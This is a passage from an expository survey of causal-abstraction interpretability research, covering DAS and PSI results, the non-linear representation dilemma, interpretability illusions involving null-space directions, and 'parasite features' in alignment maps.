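*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on a competition based on the benchmark, describes two further methods from a single team. Both extend DAS with a non-linear step. One applies a squashing function (tanh) to the coordinates, and the other adds a small neural network during training.

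The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry is the IIA in per cent averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets. The row for random directions and the last row come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, and the last row is for the method of the same name (PSI).

| Method | Position of answer, colour questions | Position of answer, science questions | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
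|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 62 (62) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Individual neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| DAS with tanh | – | – | 53 (65) | 84 (89) |
| DAS with a small network | 81 (94) | – | – | 83 (89) |
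| PSI | 80 (91) | 80 (92) | 52 (64) | 64 (77) |

DAS beat the other original methods on all four variables. SAE features did no better than individual neurons, and for this model they did worse. This is disappointing, because SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available SAEs that other researchers had trained for general use, so other SAEs might do better.

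Random directions score 62% on continents because half the questions ask about something else, and those answers should not change. A method that changes almost nothing can therefore reach most of DAS's average score of 75%. Swapping the whole vector scores even lower on average than swapping random directions, because it changes answers that should stay the same.

The averages over layers in the table penalise a method for failing in layers that may not contain the variable. The best-layer figures avoid this, but each is the highest of many scores and so is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

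Every method has difficulty finding the carry variable. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, Mueller and colleagues judged that all the original methods performed at chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities from a poor search, because nobody knows independently whether the models have the variable.

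The non-linear methods made large gains on cities but none on the carry, where only the tanh version was tested. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn to compute the variable rather than find it in the model, and they want further checks before anyone counts the gains as discoveries. The small-network version is more flexible than the tanh version but did about as well, so extra flexibility does not obviously explain the improvement.

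### Dispensing with the algorithm

DAS gets its target answers by running the high-level model, so the researcher has to write a working algorithm before the search can start. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI) is based on the observation that the training procedure and IIA use only the algorithm's answer after each swap. With PSI, the researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, instead of an algorithm.

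For the colour questions, the list is the four option letters in the order they appear. The rule is that the base should adopt the source's preferred position, as given by the language model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to C, the second option, and 0.05 to each of the other three letters. These add up to 0.85, and dividing by that total gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. The four resulting numbers are the model's "reading" of the question.

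PSI searches for orthonormal directions and swaps along them with the same formula as DAS. It trains the directions so that the base's reading after the swap matches the source's reading before it. The researcher can pair inputs at random without knowing their correct answers. For the questions about cities, the reading should change only if the base question asks about the swapped attribute.

On the multiple-choice and addition tasks, PSI's best layer equalled or beat the published DAS score in 10 of 12 comparisons and was about a point lower in the other two. However, the paper removed PSI's advantage in data and training at only one location, the last token in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. There, averaged over three runs, standard PSI scored 90.2% on the answer-position variable and DAS scored 91.7%. The gap is fewer than two of the 122 test pairs. The claim that PSI matches DAS is reasonable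 for that variable, but one location is limited evidence for the whole benchmark.

On the city task, PSI did worse than DAS in all six comparisons, probably because the model's readings were poor. Its top-ranked entry in the list was the correct continent for only 43.8% of prompts, partly because a single list mixed continents, countries and languages. Training on the model's own answers works less well when the model spreads its probability over many of them.

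A further experiment tested what DAS gains from its carefully constructed pairs. Randomly re-pairing sources with bases changed the score by only 0.07 percentage points when the targets came from the model, and lowered it by 1.3 points when they came from the algorithm. Drawing sources from a narrower set of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points. In this experiment, at least, the variety of the sources mattered much more than how they were paired with bases.

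Training on the model's own answers works better than training on the correct ones when the model is wrong. Gemma-2-2B answered about 80% of the science questions correctly. The researchers trained one set of directions on the model's answers and another on the correct answers, then tested both on pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, the model gave the source's wrong answer to the base question in 85.9% of cases with the first set and 72.1% with the second. A swap is supposed to transfer what the model has computed, including its mistakes, so the first set describes the model better. On the benchmark, which leaves out questions that the model gets wrong, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.5% to 70.0%.

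PSI can also set a variable without a source input. A small additional component, trained together with the directions, takes a requested reading and computes the change to the activations. The model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time for the position of the answer and 63.7% of the time for the carry, where chance was 50%.

PSI reduces what the researcher has to write down, but it still needs a causal hypothesis. A researcher who lists four positions and says that the source's position should replace the base's is claiming that the model has a variable with four values that can be set independently of the letters. How much work PSI saves depends on the variable. For 47 + 28, the list has to contain 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so the researcher must already know how to add. The main experiments also used correct answers to exclude questions that the model got wrong.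 Removing that filter lowered the score by 0.9 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 points on Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

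## How flexible the alignment map may be

Distributed abstraction permits any invertible alignment map, but DAS considers only rotations. Researchers usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each concept in a linear subspace of its activations, such as a direction or the plane spanned by two directions. A stricter hypothesis is that each concept has its own neurons, in which case the researcher needs no map. A looser one is that a concept can take any non-linear form, which a rotation may be unable to isolate.

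The evidence on whether networks encode concepts linearly is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found non-linear encodings of grammatical structure in language models and of sequences in recurrent networks, and another that found numbers arranged along a helix. The helix, like the circle of months and weekdays, doesn't necessarily contradict the linear hypothesis, because one version of the hypothesis lets a concept occupy several dimensions as long as concepts add and scale linearly. Still, a researcher who suspects that rotations miss something has a reason to try more flexible maps.

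### Any algorithm can fit any network

If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment proves nothing about the network. Sutter and colleagues show that every algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that vary continuously.
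2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. A narrow layer or a ReLU can break this condition, but transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet it if their arithmetic is exact.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it. Some language models may have tokens that they can never output, though this seems to be rare.
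4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers swaps in which the new values come from real inputs, which are the swaps that researchers normally run.

Network A, the adder with L1 = z, L2 = x, L3 = x + y and output L1 + L3, illustrates how the proof works. A far-fetched algorithm that always gives the right sum uses a variable P, which is 1 if x is odd and 0 if x is even. It rounds x down to an even number, then adds P, y and z. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's P with the source's changes it from 1 to 0, so the algorithm returns 0 + 0 + 3 + 5 = 8.

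We can now construct a map that gives each of the 1,000 single-digit inputs three code numbers, one for each coordinate. No two inputs share a code number in any coordinate, so any one of the three identifies the whole input and therefore the value of P. We pair the first coordinate with P. After the swap, the first code number comes from the source and the other two come from the base. No real input has this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose activations that no input produces and that make the network output 8, such as L1 = 3.5, L2 = 0 and L3 = 4.5. Real inputs always give whole numbers, so infinitely many fractional values are left for the other combinations. Doing this for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives an IIA of 100%.

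Network A still doesn't compute whether x is odd. The map identifies both inputs from their codes, and we built the algorithm's answer into the activations the map returns. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Spare activations always remain, even with infinitely many inputs, because the inputs can be listed one by one and so use up only a negligible part of the real numbers.

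The fifth condition matters only when the swap changes nothing, since the map must then return the network's own activations. IIA rarely tests this case, because the base and source are usually different inputs. A network that fails the task could therefore still get a high score.

### Maps that gradient descent can find

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could do so with three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one like the map in DAS, and a reversible network (RevNet), which is non-linear and can be run backwards exactly. They could make the RevNet more powerful by adding layers or widening it, and they scored all the maps on held-out data.

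On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps gave the familiar pattern, in which the scores for "both equalities" and "left equality" fall substantially by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so a researcher using this map would have no reason to think the layers differed. The most powerful map also reached over 80% IIA for "both equalities" in the first layer of an untrained network, in the best of five runs. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

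In practice, flexible maps did not make every algorithm fit. The third algorithm, which copies the first object and is the least plausible of the three, stayed at about 50% in the trained network with every map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training had not found one. Among 1.28 million inputs, they found no two with the same activations, which suggests that the network had kept the necessary information. A RevNet trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never exceeded 55%, even on its own training data, probably because it lacked the capacity for such a complicated map. In the third layer, the activations for inputs that agreed on both equalities could be as little as 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not, so the map had to separate almost identical activations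 to recover the first object.

A further experiment is more worrying because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ each be true if a certain pair of objects match. The network had to compute

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) = q \land (p \lor r)$$

The two sides always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the left-hand form in its second layer and another to follow the right-hand form, then froze the weights and tested both forms on each network. Half the swaps should have changed the answer, so if none had any effect, the score would be about 50%.

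| Network trained to follow | Left-hand form, linear map | Right-hand form, linear map | Both forms, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand form | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| Right-hand form | about 65% | about 100% | 100% for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the non-linear map did not distinguish the two. Ordinary networks might favour linear maps less, because the training here had assigned each variable to its own neurons, which guaranteed that these networks satisfied the linear hypothesis.

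### Aligning language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on language models with indirect object identification, a task that interpretability researchers often use. The model reads a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna", the person who receives the drink. The names, including the answer, follow the order ABBA. If Anna gives the drink instead, the order is ABAB and the answer is "Ben".

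The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the order is ABAB. The algorithm returns the second name if it is and the first name otherwise. Swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB text should therefore make the model answer "Ben" to the example above.

Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a RevNet as the map, all four could be aligned perfectly with the algorithm while their weights were still random. After training, the 31M and 70M models scored somewhat lower. The researchers suggest that small models' activations bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

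The 410M model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet aligned it almost perfectly at every stage, including before then. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

However, when Sutter and colleagues tested five more versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random start, they found no good alignment in one of them, even with a complex map. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough. This is plausible, because in one of the other experiments the map's error stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. If they had stopped that experiment at step 5,000, they would have wrongly concluded that no alignment existed.

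### The dilemma and its precedent

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the network uses but stores in a non-linear form, while an unrestricted map will find variables that the network doesn't use. One compromise is to accept the simplest map that works, but this requires a measure of simplicity and a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and there is no accepted version of either.

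The 410M results seem to support linear maps, since only those maps' scores tracked what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

Researchers had a similar dispute about probes around 2020. A powerful probe can predict a grammatical property very accurately because it has learned to work the property out, even if the network has not. Several remedies were available:

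- Hewitt and Liang controlled for how much a probe could simply memorise.
- Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, instead of reporting one accuracy score.
- Voita and Titov used minimum description length, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of information to make its predictions.
- Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels.

None of these remedies settled the dispute, according to Sutter and colleagues, but they can be adapted to alignment maps. Arora and colleagues have already applied the memorisation control to causal abstraction, and the comparison of RevNets of different depths on the 410M model is a simple version of the second remedy. The problem is arguably worse for maps than for probes. A probe only reads activations, whereas a map also determines which activations go back into the network, so it can help produce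 the answer the researcher scores it on.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table such as the one for Network A is useless for inputs not in it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their theorem and describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. A researcher can therefore require the map to work on inputs unlike those in its training data.

In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer align the untrained 410M model, even with a complex map, so the perfect scores for random networks had apparently depended on particular names. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map still scored fairly high.

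This is a good reason to routinely test alignments on new names, numbers or topics. But it only distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which doesn't establish whether an algorithm is correct. In the experiment with $p$, $q$ and $r$, the non-linear map gave the wrong algorithm a high score on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. A harder test might have exposed the mistake, but Sutter and colleagues report none for that task.

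### Making the map part of the hypothesis

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) trace the debate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An early answer was that some mapping must match the system's changes of state to the computation's steps. Critics replied with "triviality arguments", which purport to show that far too many systems meet this requirement. David Chalmers proposed the stricter requirement that the system have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that idea precise, but the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that matching causal relations is not enough if we may divide the system into parts however we like.

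Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which a small change of variables is enough to turn one algorithm into another. In the hierarchical equality task, suppose that a system stores only two intermediate values:

$$D_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad D_2 = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

It then outputs $D_2$. We can keep $D_1$ and replace $D_2$ with a new variable, $B_2 = (D_1 = D_2)$. Without interventions, $B_2$ is true exactly when $x_3$ and $x_4$ match. The change is invertible, and the re-described system is the "both equalities" algorithm, even under interventions. But the original system never stored whether the second pair matched. Intervening on only the first equality in the new description requires setting both $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the original system. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are stored as 0 or 1 on two separate neurons, no linear map can make this change of variables, so a researcher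 restricted to rotations would not confuse the two algorithms in that case.

Whether we should allow the change depends on what we want to claim. Geiger and colleagues point out that we often decide what an internal state represents by its role in an algorithm, so permissive maps lead to too many claims about representation. They think which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

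One defence of causal abstraction is that the restriction on maps is part of the hypothesis. If any map is allowed, the claim that a network computes both equalities is too weak to test. Adding that the network stores each equality in its own linear subspace in layer 1 makes the claim testable, and the corresponding claim for layer 3 did fail. Sutter and colleagues themselves define a type of abstraction in which the map must come from a family named in advance. One argument for choosing linear maps is that each layer begins by multiplying activations by weights, so it can read a direction in one step. The rest of the network may not easily be able to use a variable that takes a ten-layer RevNet to extract.

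Assuming linear storage answers the charge that causal abstraction is empty, but this stronger hypothesis makes failures harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, or it may mean only that the network stores the variables in another form. A researcher who assumes linear storage also can't treat a good score as independent confirmation of that assumption. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage.

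Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for restrictions on the alignment map in causal representation learning, which studies when data determine the underlying variables. One of the field's methods learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under stated assumptions, it recovers those concepts up to their order and scale, which rules out the arbitrary mixing that makes unrestricted maps uninformative. However, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. The guarantee also applies only to the extent that a real language model meets the assumptions.

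### Several explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, one network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough for them to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations, such as

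$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (\lnot a \land b)$$

They tested two research strategies. One is to first locate a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour by itself, and then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations in terms of logical operations that were consistent with its activations, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

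The other strategy, used in causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that play the role of its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms and found perfect alignments for both, each in several places. They searched only over sets of neurons, so these alignments arose even though the map was more restricted than in DAS.

Different explanations, such as "left equality" and "both equalities", can both be true of one network. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they addressed the same behaviour and simplified the network in the same way, but disagreed about the algorithm or its location.

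XOR is an extreme case, however, because its four possible inputs give only 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which leaves few chances to refute a wrong explanation. A task with more possible inputs allows more tests, but it also has more possible algorithms, and in a large network nobody can check them all. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

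Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that does so successfully, but understanding how the network works may require stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that point to the same explanation. As with probes, accepting any successful explanation is hardest to justify when the inputs change, because rival explanations may then make different predictions.

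### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In the more recent *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models work in the same way, without choosing an explanation of how they work. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

To test this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. In each round, they check whether two variants of the same model are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the other model. If the two models work the same way, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, the score is 0.

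Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants with different weights and architectures. Models with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

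They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could study the 160M Pythia model and apply what they learn about this task to the 2.8B model.

The six hand-written algorithms are better evidence than the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia, because the variants of each algorithm had different architectures. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both their training data and their circuits, and either difference could make their activations less similar. Sun and Toneva also cannot explain why two of the Pythia models scored unusually high with particular GPT-2 models. The scores are hard to compare across experiments. For example, GPT-2 identifying parts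 of speech and GPT-2 predicting ordinary text scored 0.48, slightly higher than two different sorting algorithms.

The method still has the earlier difficulties. It measures similarity with linear transformations, so it may miss that two models store the same variables in different non-linear forms. For the language models, it also relies on a known circuit to decide which parts can be altered safely, and Méloux and colleagues found that a network may have many such circuits.

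## Subspaces that control the output without being used by the model

Restricting the alignment map to rotations stops it from acting as a lookup table, but the model may still not use the directions the search finds. A direction in activation space can combine two others, one that varies with the input and one that affects the output. Swapping activations along the combined direction can change the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even though the model never connects those two directions.

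*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a false rule of English grammar, in which the verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. The rule gives "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are", and no competent language model follows it. Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine), another records its grammatical number, and the model produces a plural verb whenever the number coordinate is above 0. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so "man" might have the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "woman" (1, −0.5).

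Take "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, and swap along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinate along this direction is $-1.5/\sqrt{2}$ on the base and $0.5/\sqrt{2}$ on the source, so it has to rise by $\sqrt{2}$. Converting that back adds 1 to both gender and number:

$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)$$

The value for number is now above 0 and the verb becomes plural, even though both subjects were singular and gender never determined the verb's form. No simpler swap has this effect.

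| Swapped from "woman" into "man" | Coordinates after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Gender alone | (1, −0.5) | is |
| Number alone | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Both coordinates | (1, −0.5) | is |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0.5) | are |

The opposite swap, from "man" into "woman", gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Swaps between two subjects of the same gender change nothing, because their coordinates are equal. From these results alone, the source's gender seems to control the verb.

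### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an earlier and narrower version of the problem, called an interpretability illusion. In this version, the direction that distinguishes the inputs is causally disconnected, so changes along it cannot affect the output. The steering direction is dormant, which means that it could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

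Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves $h_3$ unchanged, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

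Transformer activations can vary with the input along many directions that don't affect anything later in the network. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 activations at each token and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers. The matrix's null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification, the task in which Ben gives a drink and the model should name Anna as the recipient. Earlier researchers had worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect whether the repeated name (the giver's) came first or second. Other heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the right name. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output,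 carries the signal between them. The feed-forward part of layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

They used DAS to find two directions for the position of the names, one in that feed-forward layer and one in the residual stream just after it, and tested both on sentences with new names, places and wording. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of its original value. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the answer the swap is supposed to produce.

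| Swapped activations | Feed-forward layer: fall in log odds | Feed-forward layer: answers changed | Residual stream: fall in log odds | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

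The direction in the feed-forward layer nearly halved the log odds, yet swapping the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared without the null-space part, which cannot affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. (No direction there is disconnected from everything downstream, so the researchers removed the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read.)

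A second reason to trust the direction that DAS found in the residual stream is that it resembles one calculated from the name-copying heads, the direction that would most shift their attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score about 0.03. DAS therefore found roughly the direction that the later layers use.

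Even after its weights were replaced with random numbers, the feed-forward layer still contained a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was stronger than the original direction's. This is good evidence that the original direction did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in a feed-forward layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's null-space component. They also showed that some of the small edits researchers make to a layer's weights to change a stored fact are nearly equivalent to interventions along such a direction. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

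Makelov and colleagues admit that "illusion" presupposes a true explanation, which nobody knows how to define in general. Another interpretation is that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel. In the copying network, swapping along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4, swapping along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4, and doing both leaves it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation less likely in a language model, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. They also argue that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

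### Is it wrong to use the null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a direction the model uses may overlap with the null space, because activations vary with the inputs and nothing keeps this variation out of the null space.

They demonstrate this with $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that intervening with only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas intervening with the full direction raises it to 5. The faithful direction would lose 80% of its effect and therefore count as an illusion.

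However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the remainder. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, although their footnote says it would make the loss larger. Swapping along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The illusory direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes. With only one output, the copying network is too small for this test to distinguish the two directions.

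The counterexample therefore doesn't show that the test rejects faithful directions, but it does show that overlap with the null space is not by itself a sign of unfaithfulness, because $h_3$ carries the signal even though most of its length lies in the null space. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinctions in the copying network artificial, since rotating its hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$. Their claim about GPT-2 assumes that the boundaries between attention heads and feed-forward layers are meaningful.

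In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They regard a swap that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they object to measuring log odds. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by about half but the model behaves as before. In GPT-2, the average odds were about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% fall in log odds would leave them at roughly 6 or 7 to 1, which is a real change but rarely enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and three with effects of this size would change the answer.

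The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so the experiment tested only whether intervening on that direction made the model give the source's answer. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could do this, and that a direction fitted to one pair would probably not work for others.

When they repeated the experiment on names, they got almost the same results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They also found that IIA rose through layer 8, from about 11% at the input to 48% at the output of the attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer. The two groups therefore agree on where the signal is. Because the feed-forward direction scored so low, a researcher who relied on IIA would not have mistaken it for the real one, but this defence of DAS fails if a spurious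 direction scores well.

### Parasite features

The spurious directions in *Parasite Features* score well. Sutter and colleagues start by describing a causal variable with two functions. The input function $f(x)$ gives the variable's value, here 0 or 1, and the output function $g(x, v)$ gives the answer when the variable has the value $v$. In the false rule, $f$ gives the subject's gender and $g$ chooses the verb.

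A direction $d$ is discriminative if, for some threshold $\delta_d > 0$, the coordinate $d \cdot h$ is above $\delta_d$ whenever $f(x) = 1$ and below $-\delta_d$ whenever $f(x) = 0$. A direction $r$ is a steering direction if, for some threshold $\delta_r > 0$, the network answers $g(x, 1)$ whenever $r \cdot h$ is above $\delta_r$ and $g(x, 0)$ whenever $r \cdot h$ is below $-\delta_r$. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along $d$ to push activations along $r$, even though $d$ and $r$ are causally independent in the model.

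"Causally independent" has no formal definition here, but Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they believe are generally sufficient: the directions concern unrelated concepts in the training data, and moving along $d$ does not shift the boundary that $r$ controls. Calling something a parasite therefore takes some judgement, which is easy for gender and verbs but harder for the steps of an addition.

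The illusion of 2023 is a special case of a parasite feature. In general, a parasite feature's discriminative direction need not lie in a null space, because the model may use it for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Its steering direction may also be active in normal use. Removing the null-space part therefore does not protect against parasite features. Searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues had recommended, does not either, since Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features there.

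Their main theorem gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map aligns a network with the algorithm made from $f$ and $g$:

1. A steering direction exists for $g$.
2. A discriminative direction exists for $f$.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the activations are well enough separated:

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + \delta_r}{2\delta_d}$$

The gap is the smallest distance between any input's coordinate along $r$ and the thresholds at $\pm\delta_r$. The spread is the largest difference along $d$ between two inputs of the same class, and max is the largest absolute value along $r$.

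The proof builds the map. If $d$ and $r$ are at right angles, a swap with this map has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)(d + \lambda r)$$

It reads the difference between the inputs along $d$ and writes it along $d + \lambda r$, where the researcher or the training procedure chooses $\lambda$. Inputs from different classes differ by more than $2\delta_d$ along $d$. $\lambda$ must be large enough for this difference to push any activation past the steering threshold, but small enough that differences within a class don't push any activation past it. The third condition guarantees that such a value exists.

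For example, suppose gender varies between 0.95 and 1.05 for feminine subjects and between −1.05 and −0.95 for masculine ones, while number stays at −0.5. With $\delta_d = 0.9$ and $\delta_r = 0.1$, the gap is 0.4, the spread is 0.1 and max is 0.5. The left side of the condition is 4 and the right side is about 0.33, so any $\lambda$ between those values works. With $\lambda = 1$, swapping from a feminine subject into a masculine one raises number to at least 1.4, while a swap between two subjects of the same gender moves it by at most 0.1.

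A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the difference. For example, swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moved number by only half the difference in gender. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, mainly that $\delta_d$ exceeds max + $\delta_r$. The example meets these conditions, since 0.9 is greater than 0.6, but activations in a real model may not be so well separated.

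The proof also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. The theorem for unrestricted maps listed this condition, but this one does not. The false rule fails the condition because a normal model writes "is" after "the woman". The experiment on that rule required only that swaps within a gender leave the odds of the two verb forms unchanged.

### False agreement and the carried one

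The theorem allows any invertible linear map, but the experiments needed only slightly more than a rotation. The researchers rotated the activations and applied an invertible linear transformation to only the first two of the new coordinates. They then swapped only the first coordinate. Using two coordinates also let them plot the result.

They first trained this map on the false rule in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects, and tested it on 50 others. Swaps strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that the rule predicts, most of all in layer 4. Plain rotations had weaker but noticeable effects. At the best layer in Qwen2-1.5B, swaps changed the log odds by 2.83 with the enlarged map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation (2.53) did about as well as the enlarged map (2.46), and they leave open whether rotations find parasites there too.

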